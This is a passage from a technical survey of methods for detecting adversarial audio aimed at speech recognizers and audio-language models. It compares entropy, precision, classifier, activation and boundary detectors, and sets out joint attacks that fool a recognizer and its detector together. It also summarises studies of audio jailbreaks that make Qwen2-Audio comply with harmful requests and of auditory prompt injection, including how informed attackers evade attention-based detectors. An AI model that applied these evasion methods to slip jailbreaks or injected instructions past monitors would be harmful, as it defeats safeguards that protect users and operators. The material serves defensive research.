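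*WaveGuard* did not test spectral gating, but there is some evidence about similar methods. The denoising-robust attack of Jayashankar and colleagues withstood spectral subtraction. *Dompteur* (2021) describes a successful attack on a modified version of Kaldi that computed gradients through both a band-pass filter and a filter that removes sounds people cannot hear.

Some attacks survive spectral gating even though they weren't designed to. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tested gating against an attack on a language model that accepts audio. After full-strength gating, the attack still worked 70% of the time when the system received the original file, but never when the attacker had played the audio aloud and recorded it. Weaker gating failed as a defense. Filtering may therefore be more useful against attacks played over the air than against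 uploaded files.

The filter check would probably not stop an attacker who optimized through it, but nobody knows how much noise such an attack would need. The perturbation would have to produce the target text, keep the score normal and still work after filtering, and each requirement restricts the search. An experiment could measure this by starting from the quiet two-score attack, adding the loss on the filtered recording, and reporting both detectors' results at several noise levels.

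### Later detectors based on output distributions

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) retested DistriBlock's mean entropy on other recognizers, including Whisper. Against targeted attacks on English speech, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.99. The signal therefore exists in Whisper, which generates text one token at a time, as well as in CTC models.

Their new detector runs the recognizer in three number formats and compares the transcripts. Two formats use 16 bits per number but divide them differently between range and precision, and the third uses 32 bits. Rounding differences rarely affect a normal transcript, but they often disrupt an attack tuned to a single format. The detector had an AUROC above 0.9 on wav2vec 2.0 and recurrent recognizers but only 0.75 to 0.86 on Transformers and Whisper, where DistriBlock did better.

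The researchers also combined the two ideas. One hybrid uses the mean entropy together with the disagreement between transcripts, and the other uses the mean entropy in each of the three formats. They then ran 1,000-step adaptive attacks on three German wav2vec 2.0 recognizers, on which ordinary attacks had a segmental signal-to-noise ratio of 19 to 20 dB:

| Detector | Noise level of the adaptive attack | AUROC |
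|---|---|---|
| Precision comparison | 17.4 to 18.8 dB | 0.47–0.48 |
| DistriBlock | 14.5 to 15.3 dB | 0.68–0.70 |
| Entropy and precision comparison | 8.4 to 10.1 dB | 0.63–0.64 |
| Entropy in three formats | −0.5 to 3.6 dB | 0.47–0.53 |

Every adaptive example produced exactly the target text. Against DistriBlock, the attack needed only 4 to 5 dB more noise than an ordinary attack, or about three times the power. In the 2024 tests, the main adaptive attack on a German wav2vec 2.0 recognizer had needed more than 30 dB extra. The newer attack evaded detection less completely, since DistriBlock's AUROC of about 0.69 was still better than chance. Even so, it is further evidence that evading DistriBlock doesn't require the extreme noise of the original attack.

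The hybrids forced the attacker to make the perturbation louder, and Pizarro and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that people would easily hear it. Being audible helps only if somebody is listening and recognizes the noise as an attack. A service that transcribes uploaded files has no listener. It could add a test for loud noise, but that would also flag recordings of people speaking in noisy places.

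Large language models that accept audio may behave differently under attack. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) examines a detector that hides some of the audio tokens and measures how much the model's output distribution changes. The score is KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p), where p is the distribution before hiding tokens and q is the distribution after. The detector worked better when it hid fewer tokens. The paper's explanation is that the models are overconfident on adversarial audio, which weakens the effect of hiding tokens.

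This is nearly the opposite of the uncertainty that DistriBlock looks for, and closer to the confident wrong answers of attacked image classifiers.

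## Classifiers trained to recognize perturbed audio

Comparison and uncertainty detectors measure how a recognizer responds to a recording, but a learned classifier can work from the sound alone. It needs no second recognizer or repeated transcription, and it can protect a recognizer whose probabilities are unavailable. However, it needs examples of attacks to train on, and an attacker may use a method that those examples don't include.

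In *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019) built one dataset with a white-box attack and another with a black-box attack. They trained the same network on each dataset and tested it on both.

### Two datasets and a small network

The white-box dataset uses the Carlini–Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, with clips from Common Voice. Because the lengths of the clip and target text might affect detection, the researchers chose clips of 1–2, 3–4 and 6–7 seconds and three targets: "open all doors", "switch off wifi connection" and a 14-word request for a restaurant reservation. They attacked 100 clips of each length with each target, which gave 900 adversarial recordings. Another 900 clips, 300 of each length, served as normal examples.

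The black-box dataset uses a keyword recognizer, a much simpler system that identifies which of a few words is in a one-second clip. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidate perturbations and keeps the ones that bring the output closest to the target. The researchers took 20 clips of each of ten words from Google's Speech Commands collection and made nine adversarial versions of each clip, one for each of the other words. The dataset contains these 1,800 adversarial clips and 1,800 normal ones.

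The classifier receives 40 MFCCs for each frame. The longest recording has 698 frames, and the researchers padded all others with zeros to that length, so every input is a 698 by 40 grid. Three convolutional layers, with 64, 64 and 32 filters, scan the grid for local patterns. Each filter covers only two frames and two coefficients, which should make the network sensitive to small changes. A layer of 128 neurons then combines the results, and the output is "normal" or "adversarial".

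Three-quarters of each dataset went into training and the rest into testing, and no clip had attacked versions in both parts. The researchers ran every experiment ten times. The average accuracies were as follows:

| Training data | Tested on white-box dataset | Tested on black-box dataset |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| Black-box | 48.8% | 98.4% |
| Both | 95.5% | 96.4% |

The network was very accurate on the attack it trained on, but after training on the black-box attack, it did no better than guessing on the white-box one. Training on both attacks fixed this, but the error rate on the white-box dataset was 4.5%, compared with 0.7% after training on the white-box attack alone. A defender who keeps adding new attacks to the training data may therefore lose some accuracy on the old ones.

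Samizade and colleagues report only accuracy, without separating false alarms from missed attacks. In the best case, an even split would mean about 7,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million recordings. The split matters even more for the 48.8% accuracy. On balanced data, a detector that flags nearly everything and one that flags nearly nothing both have an accuracy of about 50%, but the first would make a voice assistant unusable, while the second would leave it usable but miss nearly every attack.

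### The trace of one algorithm

A classifier can learn to separate clean from adversarial recordings using any feature that differs between them. If one algorithm generated all the adversarial recordings in the training set, that algorithm's artifacts are enough to tell the two apart, and nothing in training requires the classifier to learn features that other attacks share.

The two attacks alter audio differently. Samizade and colleagues show spectrograms of a person saying "yes", attacked with each method so that it would be recognized as "right". The white-box attack changed the speech less, and the two perturbations had different patterns where nobody was speaking. Pauses are a good place to look for a perturbation because they contain little else. *NCCR* (2025) describes an earlier detector for speaker recognition that also relies on this, and on normal speech having little energy at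 high frequencies.

Although the white-box perturbations were much fainter than the black-box ones, the network detected them slightly more reliably. The researchers attribute this to the distinctive patterns of the white-box perturbations, whereas the black-box ones resemble everyday noise. With this kind of detector, a perturbation's regularity may therefore affect detection more than its loudness.

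When the researchers left one of the three target sentences out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy was still between 99.3% and 99.8%. This fits the explanation above, because a new target changes the text that the attack optimizes for but not the loss function, optimizer, loudness limit or recognizer, so the perturbation should have much the same texture. The test shows that the network did not simply memorize three sentences, but it provides little evidence about how well the network would detect attacks made with different software.

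*Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (Villalba, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) gives more direct evidence that attacks leave recognizable traces. The work was part of a program by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to identify the tools behind an attack, so the researchers wanted traces specific to one algorithm. They trained a network to classify audio as normal speech or one of eight attacks against speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. The network was right 90% of the time, and many of its mistakes were between similar attacks. For example, it mistook nearly half of the examples from one version of PGD for another version that measures the size of the perturbation differently.

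Networks trained without any Carlini–Wagner attacks were then tested on whether they could tell if two recordings contained the same kind of attack. Performance was measured by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, so guessing gives 50%. The rate was 8% to 13% for attacks in the training data and 37% to 44% for variants of Carlini–Wagner.

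When the researchers transferred the network that identified attack types to speech recognition, it classified only 5% of recordings correctly and labeled about half of the attacked ones normal. They then trained a new final classifier on 100 recordings from the new task. Accuracy rose to 50%, but the classifier still mistook 69% of normal recordings for attacks.

A network trained to estimate only the loudness of the perturbation transferred better. In the speech recognition task, it classified 82% of normal recordings as normal and estimated the loudness to within 10 dB for more than 88% of attacks with a signal-to-noise ratio of up to 40 dB. Every additive perturbation has some loudness, whereas its finer traces depend on the attack algorithm. But loudness is least helpful for detecting the faintest attacks, and the network classified 76% of attacks at 60 dB as normal.

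The paper's abstract reports an equal error rate of about 19% for detecting unknown attacks and calls it promising. That rate applies when the recording is already known to be adversarial and the only question is whether the attack is new. The rate was 37% when normal recordings were included.

### Other differences between the datasets

The attacks may not entirely explain the low accuracies in the study by Samizade and colleagues. Their two datasets also differ in speech collection, recognizer and clip length, and a classifier can detect all of these differences.

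Clip length may be the most serious problem. If 698 frames correspond to about seven seconds, a one-second clip fills only a seventh of the grid and the rest is padding. The layer of 128 neurons has separate weights for each position in the grid, so a network trained only on the black-box dataset has largely arbitrary weights for the many positions where it never received sound. It could therefore fail on a six-second clip from the white-box dataset regardless of the attack. The white-box dataset includes clips of one to two seconds, so a network trained on it is better prepared for the short clips in the black-box dataset. This difference could explain much of the gap between 49% and 82%.

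A fairer test would run both attacks on the same clips and the same recognizer. Villalba and colleagues came closer to this by using the same speech collection and the same kind of target for known and unknown attacks, and performance still dropped sharply on the unknown ones. The conclusion that such classifiers generalize poorly is therefore well supported, even if the 49% figure exaggerates how poorly.

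The researchers did not add noise to the normal clips to match the perturbations, so the network might have learned to detect any faint added noise. That would be a serious fault, because most noise is harmless. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) compared an untargeted PGD attack with random noise that had the same peak limit. At one setting, random noise raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.3% to 5.6%, while the attack raised it to 82.1%. A useful detector should flag the attacked audio but not the audio with random noise.

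*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the detection of adversarial audio on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. The attack adds a perturbation to a spoken harmful request so that the model complies instead of refusing. With 50 requests, two simple measures of the sound distinguished attacked recordings from clean normal ones with AUROCs of 0.92 and 1.00. When the normal recordings had added noise or MP3 or Opus compression, the AUROCs fell to 0.64 and 0.57. A classifier trained on the energy in 80 frequency bands still reached 0.999.

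So a trained classifier can learn to detect more than the presence of noise, and the missing control may not have affected the results on known attacks much. But this study used only one attack method and one synthetic voice for all the requests. A second classifier, trained on the model's internal activations, also detected weaker and stronger versions of the attack perfectly, although these versions worked on only 32% and 40% of requests. It evidently detected traces of the attack method whether or not the attack succeeded.

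### Unusual activations inside the recognizer

A detector can also avoid depending on one attack's trace by learning only how the recognizer responds to normal speech. In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020) look for groups of neurons with unusually high activations. They record the activations that several hundred normal clips produce in one layer. For a new recording, they then give each neuron at each time step a p-value, which is roughly the share of normal clips with an activation at least as high. A p-value of 0.02 means that only about 2% of normal clips reached that activation.

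Some neurons will have low p-values by chance, so the detector looks for a group in which too many are low at once. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and computes a score for the lowest one, the lowest two and so on. If the highest p-value in a group of k is α, the group's score is

k · ln(1/α)

and the recording's score is the highest of these, with α limited to at most 0.5. Sorting makes the search fast. A layer with J activations has 2ᴶ possible groups, but the best one always consists of the lowest p-values, so the detector has to check only J of them.

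Suppose a layer has ten neurons. For a normal recording with p-values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1, the highest-scoring group has four neurons and a score of 4 · ln(1/0.4), or about 3.7. If an attack gives five neurons p-values of 0.05 or less, those five score at least 5 · ln(1/0.05), or about 15.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the method on the Carlini–Wagner attack against DeepSpeech and on Qin and colleagues' psychoacoustic attack against Lingvo. They used 90 or 100 attacked recordings in each test and scanned four layers separately. The AUROCs were:

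| Recognizer and speech | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, Common Voice | 0.283 | 0.158 | 0.973 | 0.903 |
| DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | 0.568 | 0.038 | 0.982 | 0.527 |
| Lingvo, LibriSpeech | 0.755 | 0.491 | 0.571 | 0.479 |

The best results on DeepSpeech are excellent, and slightly better than the temporal-dependency detector's on the same two collections (0.936 and 0.930). Computing the scores requires no attacked recordings, but choosing the layer does, because normal speech alone doesn't show that the third layer will work and the others may not. The same layer was best on both speech collections, which is encouraging for DeepSpeech. On Lingvo, even the best layer performed much worse.

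The second layer's AUROC of 0.038 means that it separated the two groups very well, but with adversarial recordings scoring lower than clean ones. The method counts only unusually high activations, which the attack apparently made rarer in this layer. Also flagging recordings with unusually low scores might detect attacks in more layers, but this would still need testing on other attacks, since all the DeepSpeech results come from a single attack algorithm.

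### How the transcript changes nearby

*Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2022) studies the recognizer's decision boundaries, where a small change to the audio changes the transcript. Attacked recordings should lie closer to a boundary than normal ones. The detector transcribes a recording and computes the gradient of the loss for that transcript, the direction in which the recognizer's output changes fastest. It also picks a random direction at right angles to the gradient, then moves the audio one step forward and one step back along each direction to make four altered copies.

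For each copy, the detector measures how much the loss changes and how many characters of the transcript change relative to its length. This gives eight numbers per recording. The detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the numbers from normal LibriSpeech recordings and flags any recording whose numbers lie too far from the center.

The researchers tested 150 recordings of each type on two recognizers. The targeted attack is a variant of Carlini–Wagner that uses a hearing threshold to hide the noise. The table gives the share of recordings that the detector flagged:

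| Type of recording | DeepSpeech | DeepSpeech2 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack | 100% | 100% |
| Untargeted attack, many steps | 80% | 86% |
| Untargeted attack, one step | 57% | 22% |
| Normal speech with added noise | 6% | 5% |
| Normal speech, correctly transcribed | 3% | 1% |
| Normal speech, incorrectly transcribed | 4% | 8% |

The model had not trained on any attack, including these three. It also accepted about 95% of the noisy recordings, which suggests that it responds to more than noise.

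The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks makes sense because a targeted perturbation has to make the recognizer output one exact sentence, and almost any small change will break it. An untargeted perturbation only has to make the transcript wrong, so its effect can be fairly stable. The one-step attack is especially crude, and its recordings may differ little from noisy speech that the recognizer gets wrong.

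Zong and colleagues compare their overall accuracies of 87% and 82% with the 82% and 49% that Samizade and colleagues' network achieved on unknown attacks, but concede that the comparison may be unfair. It understates their result because their figures include untargeted attacks, which Samizade and colleagues did not test. Counting only targeted attacks and the three kinds of normal speech, the boundary detector classified about 97% of recordings correctly on DeepSpeech and 96% on DeepSpeech2. However, it flagged more than 4% of normal recordings overall, or over 40,000 in the example of a million.

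Like detectors that compare transcripts before and after adding noise or filtering the audio, this one measures how fragile the transcript is, so it should share their main weakness. When the researchers optimized one attack to keep its transcript stable in the directions that the detector checks, the detector did not flag it. The attack's noise was clearly visible in a spectrogram, with a peak only 11.2 dB below that of the speech.

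### Unfamiliar normal speech

A detector trained only on normal speech cannot overfit to an attack, but it can still overfit to the normal recordings in its training data. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this problem can be. Its detector is built for speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. Training places normal recordings inside the smallest possible sphere in the space of wav2vec 2.0 features, and the detector flags anything outside that sphere.

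The plain version, trained on Libri-Light audiobooks, wrongly flagged 8% of other audiobook recordings. On VoxCeleb2, a collection of speech from YouTube videos with background noise and several speakers, it wrongly flagged 66%. Its equal error rate was 37%, and adding VoxCeleb2 recordings to the training data only lowered it to 31%.

The improved version keeps a separate sphere for each of several wav2vec 2.0 layers, since different layers represent different properties of speech, and trains the network to give audiobooks and YouTube speech similar features. These changes reduced the equal error rate to 11.2% and raised the AUROC to 0.95, but the detector still mistakenly flagged 20% of the YouTube recordings, compared with 2.6% of audiobooks.

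Even these figures may be too favorable. More than 90% of the attacked test recordings had passed through a loudspeaker and a phone's microphone, while the normal ones apparently came straight from the two collections. The detector could therefore have learned partly to recognize playback. Wang and colleagues could test this by playing normal recordings through the same devices and counting the false alarms.

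Other recent detectors for speaker verification also avoid training on attacks. *MDD* (2025) uses a generative model to remove possible perturbations and flags a recording if the speaker score changes too much. It sets the threshold using only clean recordings, as does *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026). Such a threshold guarantees the chosen false positive rate only for speech like that in the clean set. An operator would need to set it with recordings of the system's intended speakers, made with the microphones and in the rooms where it will be used.

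## Attacks that fool the recognizer and the detector together

Detectors for adversarial audio do best when the attacker ignores them. An attacker who knows about the detector can make evading it part of the search for the perturbation. The general form of such a joint attack is

minimize ℓ(x + δ, t) + λ · D(x + δ) + c · ‖δ‖²

The first term is the recognition loss for the attacker's text t, and the last penalizes a loud perturbation, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The middle term is the detector loss D, which is low when the detector classifies the audio as normal. The constants λ and c weight evasion and quietness relative to matching the transcript.

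### What each kind of detector adds

For a learned classifier, D can be the classifier's score for "adversarial". The classifier is usually a neural network, so the attacker can compute its gradient just as for the recognizer. Against a detector based on output probabilities, the attacker can penalize the score's distance from a value typical of normal audio, as in the adaptive attack on DistriBlock. Against a dropout detector, the attacker adds the recognition loss computed with random neurons switched off, as in the dropout-robust attack. Against a detector that compares recognizers, the attacker adds the recognition loss of every auxiliary recognizer for the same text t.

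For comparison detectors, this sum leaves out the quantity the detector measures. Edit distance and Jaro–Winkler similarity have no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the audio usually leaves the transcript unchanged, and when the transcript does change, it jumps by at least a letter. The attacker can instead minimize each recognizer's loss for the chosen text, which has an ordinary gradient. If the recognizers all output that text, their transcripts are identical and the edit distance between them is zero.

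The objective of the joint attack in *WaveGuard* contains the recognition losses for the original and the altered recording but no edit distance. After each step, if both transcripts match the target exactly, the search lowers the loudness limit by a fifth. An attack on MVP-EARS could likewise leave the phonetic encoding and the SVM out of its objective, since identical transcripts get perfect similarity scores whatever the detector does with the text.

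One of the detectors in *WaveGuard* rounds each audio sample to 6 bits before the second transcription. The joint attack lowered this detector's AUROC to 0.11, which means the two transcripts of an attacked recording typically agreed more closely than those of a normal one. A detector could also flag unusually close agreement, but the attacker could then choose a slightly different text for each transcript.

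### Attacking several recognizers with known weights

Comparison detectors rely on weak transfer, but transfer matters only for recognizers whose gradients the attacker lacks. An attacker who has the weights of the target and all n auxiliaries can solve

minimize ℓ₀(x + δ, t) + ℓ₁(x + δ, t) + … + ℓₙ(x + δ, t) + c · ‖δ‖²

where ℓ₀ is the loss of the target recognizer and the others belong to the auxiliaries. The attack then optimizes against every recognizer directly, and nothing has to transfer. The roughly 257,000 recordings that failed to transfer between copies of DeepSpeech say little about this case, because each search used only one copy.

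Zeng and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack on MVP-EARS can succeed only if the recognizers produce similar transcripts, and that this is difficult to achieve. They are right that the transcripts must be similar. Their claim that this is difficult depends partly on the secrecy of commercial recognizers, which gives an attacker little information to work with. But they also suggest running DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and 0.1.1 together on local hardware, and both versions are open source, so an attacker can compute gradients for both.

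The results of Olivier and colleagues show that one signal can fool two recognizers. They summed the losses of wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large to fool other models, but against these two models this is a joint attack with known weights. Targeted success was 88.0% on wav2vec 2.0 and 87.2% on HuBERT, with a perturbation 30 dB below the speech. About one word in eight in each transcript therefore differed from the attacker's text, so the two transcripts would differ from each other in at most about a quarter of their words on average. Many such pairs would probably pass a similarity threshold like those in MVP-EARS, though the researchers did not test this.

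An attacker targeting only HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 could probably do better, because the search kept the version that worked best on a third model. But these two are easy to fool together because the networks are closely related. With a simpler attack, examples made on HuBERT alone produced 72% of the characters the attacker wanted on wav2vec 2.0.

ZQ-Attack provides evidence from more varied recognizers. Fang and colleagues kept a recording only if all four of their proxy recognizers returned the exact command, so a detector comparing these four would receive identical transcripts for every recording they kept. However, the perturbation began as a spoken command inside a song, so this does not show that faint noise added to ordinary speech could make all four return the same command.

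*Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* combines DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo in one attack. In 2023, it described such combinations as untried, partly because few open-source recognizers were available and each one added to the computing time. By the next year, open-source recognizers were no longer scarce, and Fang and colleagues could test their attack on 16 of them.

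Nobody appears to have published a known-weights attack on a detector that compares several recognizers. The test of ZQ-Attack against MVP-EARS relied on transfer, and *WaveGuard* compares two transcripts from a single recognizer. It is therefore unknown how much louder a perturbation must be to fool three unrelated recognizers instead of one.

If an auxiliary recognizer's weights are secret, the attacker cannot include its loss in the sum, but may still be able to attack it through queries. Fang and colleagues list an earlier attack, Occam, that uses only the final transcript. It succeeded in all digital trials but needed around 10,000 queries. Sending that many similar requests is expensive and easy for a provider to notice. An operator can make such an attack harder by using an auxiliary that outsiders cannot query and that is not derived from a public model.

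### Ten image detectors

In earlier research on images, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and showed that an informed attacker could evade every one. Six performed much worse than their designers believed, even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them.

The table shows what evasion cost the attacker for five of the detectors. Distortion is the Euclidean distance between the original and the attacked picture:

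| Detector | Pictures | Distortion without detector | Distortion of joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra class for adversarial pictures | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Classifier using the network's inner layers | Photographs | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Similarity to training pictures | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
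| Dropout uncertainty | Photographs | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The first three rows are trained classifiers, and they added only 10% to 34% to the distortion. To attack a separate classifier, Carlini and Wagner treated it and the image classifier as one network with an extra class. The score of this class was (d + 1) · m, where m is the highest score of any ordinary class and d is the detector's score, which is positive for a picture it would flag. With m = 10, the extra class wins with a score of 15 when d is 0.5 and loses with a score of 5 when d is −0.5. An ordinary targeted attack on the combined network therefore had to fool the image classifier and the detector together, and it always succeeded.

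Keeping a trained classifier's weights secret hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of one defended network on different data, attacked the copy, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the original. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than the same procedure needed on an undefended network.

Keeping a learned audio classifier secret may also protect it poorly. Targeted attacks on speech recognizers rarely transfer between models, but the classifier gives only one label for the whole recording. When Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues tested a small digit recognizer, attacks on models that give one label per clip transferred 99% of the time.

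On digits, the detector based on similarity to training pictures took the most distortion to fool. The attack's penalty for this detector dropped to zero once a picture looked more typical than half of the training set, so the search did not add distortion to make it look more typical than that. On photographs, this detector failed even without an adaptive attack, scoring the attacked photograph as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

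The dropout detector was harder to defeat. The first joint attack used the merging method, with dropout uncertainty in place of the classifier's score, but the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. The attack failed because the uncertainty was computed from the probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no constant balanced it against the rest of the objective.

The second attack sampled several fixed versions of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and searched for a picture that all of them would assign to the attacker's class. Its objective did not include uncertainty, but such a picture has low uncertainty because the versions agree on it. The attack evaded the detector 98% of the time. The distortion was close to noticeable on digits, while on photographs it grew about fivefold but stayed imperceptible.

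Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the most promising of the ten methods. They explain that it is harder to evade because an image that works whichever neurons are off must meet much the same requirements as one that transfers to an unknown network. They add that randomness might expose attacks if someone found a way to eliminate transfer. Attacks rarely transferred between older speech recognizers, which may help explain why attacks on DeepSpeech became nearly impossible at a dropout rate of 0.1. By the same reasoning, dropout might protect recognizers with self-supervised pretraining less well, because attacks transfer between them more easily.

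Another of the ten detectors blurred each picture before classifying it. Blurring removed 80% of ordinary low-confidence attacks. But a blur is mathematically one more layer at the start of the network, and an attack that included this layer needed no extra distortion. A fixed low-pass filter on audio, like the one in DistriBlock's second check, has the same weakness.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

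*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detection is closer in difficulty to classification than it seems. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without finding the right answer.

Suppose a classifier can reject inputs and is robust up to a distance ε, meaning it labels a normal input x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Tramèr showed how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2.

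The new classifier first runs the old one and returns its label if there is one. If the old classifier rejects the input, the new one searches within ε/2 of that input for one the old classifier accepts, and returns the old classifier's label for it. Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search always succeeds, because x itself is in range and the old classifier accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of the attacked one and therefore within ε of x, where every label the old classifier gives is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

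This search would take far too long for a neural network, but the result is useful for checking whether a detector's reported performance is plausible. Tramèr calculated how robust a classifier each of 14 published image detectors implied. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far more robust than any known one. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the studies had not tested adaptive attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

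The proof assumes that the detector withstands every input within the distance, not only those that known attacks find. The distance must also obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one input to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The proof gives reason to doubt a detector only if unlimited computing when the classifier is run would not make robust classifiers much easier to build. Tramèr supports this assumption with evidence but does not prove it.

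For audio, the proof can measure the distance between two recordings by the largest change to any sample. Halving that distance makes a perturbation 6 dB quieter, so if a detector withstood every perturbation up to some level, there would also exist a recognizer that transcribes correctly under every perturbation at least 6 dB below that level. Limits based on hearing thresholds are harder to use in the proof, because how audible a perturbation is depends on which recording is treated as the original.

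The comparison is also less damaging for detectors that protect voice commands. If such a detector only has to block complete commands chosen by an attacker and can let garbled words through, the implied recognizer only has to avoid outputting those commands. Such a recognizer would be much less surprising than one that is always right.

### An attention-based detector for audio-language models

In April 2026, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* measured how much an informed attacker has to give up to avoid detection. The attack uses adversarial audio to make an audio-language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The detector uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input influences the output. Under attack, these weights shift away from the user's request toward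 the audio, and a linear SVM learns to recognize the shift.

The detector caught 93% of the original attacks (its recall), and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks (its precision). When the attacker knew about the detector, recall fell to 69% and precision to 90%. The share of attacks that escaped detection rose from 7% to 31%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

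The drop in precision suggests that the researchers retrained the detector for this test. Precision would have been about 0.97 if the false positive rate and the mix of normal and attacked recordings had stayed the same. If the researchers did retrain it, the detector missed almost a third of the new attacks even after being trained on examples of them.

The paper describes a trade-off between effectiveness and detectability, because the attack works partly by shifting attention, and that shift exposes it. A defender is better off relying on this shift than on a by-product that the attacker can remove without weakening the attack. However, the trade-off was mild here.

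### Lasting protection or a delay

A joint attack usually has a drawback for the attacker, most often a louder perturbation. This drawback may offer lasting protection, or it may only reflect a poor search that later attackers will improve. A successful attack at one loudness does not prove that a quieter perturbation would fail.

*WaveGuard* provides the best evidence for lasting protection. The perturbation's peak had to be about 30 times as high as in an attack on undefended DeepSpeech to defeat mel reconstruction, and about 27 times as high to defeat linear predictive coding. Detection also declined gradually. When the perturbation's peak was 23.5 dB below that of the speech, the AUROC was still 0.92 with mel reconstruction and 0.77 with linear predictive coding.

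Whichever search method the attacker uses, the perturbation will probably have to change parts of the sound that people notice, because both kinds of reconstruction discard much of the detail that matters little to human hearing.

But in the same study, the simplest way of approximating gradients failed on both kinds of reconstruction. The attack succeeded only after the researchers programmed versions of both through which they could compute gradients. A weaker attack would therefore have made the two detectors look much stronger than they were. In the test of linear predictive coding, the attacker also had the advantage of knowing the random numbers that the detector used to rebuild the speech. Using new ones for each recording might make the attack harder.

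DistriBlock and the dropout-based image detector both performed much worse against improved attacks. Their early results therefore partly reflected how well the researchers had designed the original attacks.

Mel reconstruction may also be weaker than it looks. The attack in *WaveGuard* started from silence, whereas ZQ-Attack starts from a faint synthetic voice. That might help it evade mel reconstruction, because a detector of this kind has to leave speech recognizable, but nobody appears to have tried it.

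A defender should therefore assume that a defense which makes attacks harder only delays attackers, unless there is a good explanation for the difficulty and several different attacks have failed to reduce it. Mel reconstruction has a plausible explanation but has not yet been tested against enough attacks. A delay can still be valuable, since many attackers will use published code rather than design a new attack for one system.

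Researchers still need to measure how loud a perturbation must be to fool a comparison detector when the attacker knows the recognizers' weights. They could attack one, two and then three open-source recognizers with unrelated training and record the required loudness each time. A steep rise would suggest that extra recognizers offer some protection even when their weights are public, while a very small rise would suggest that they help only against attackers who lack those weights.
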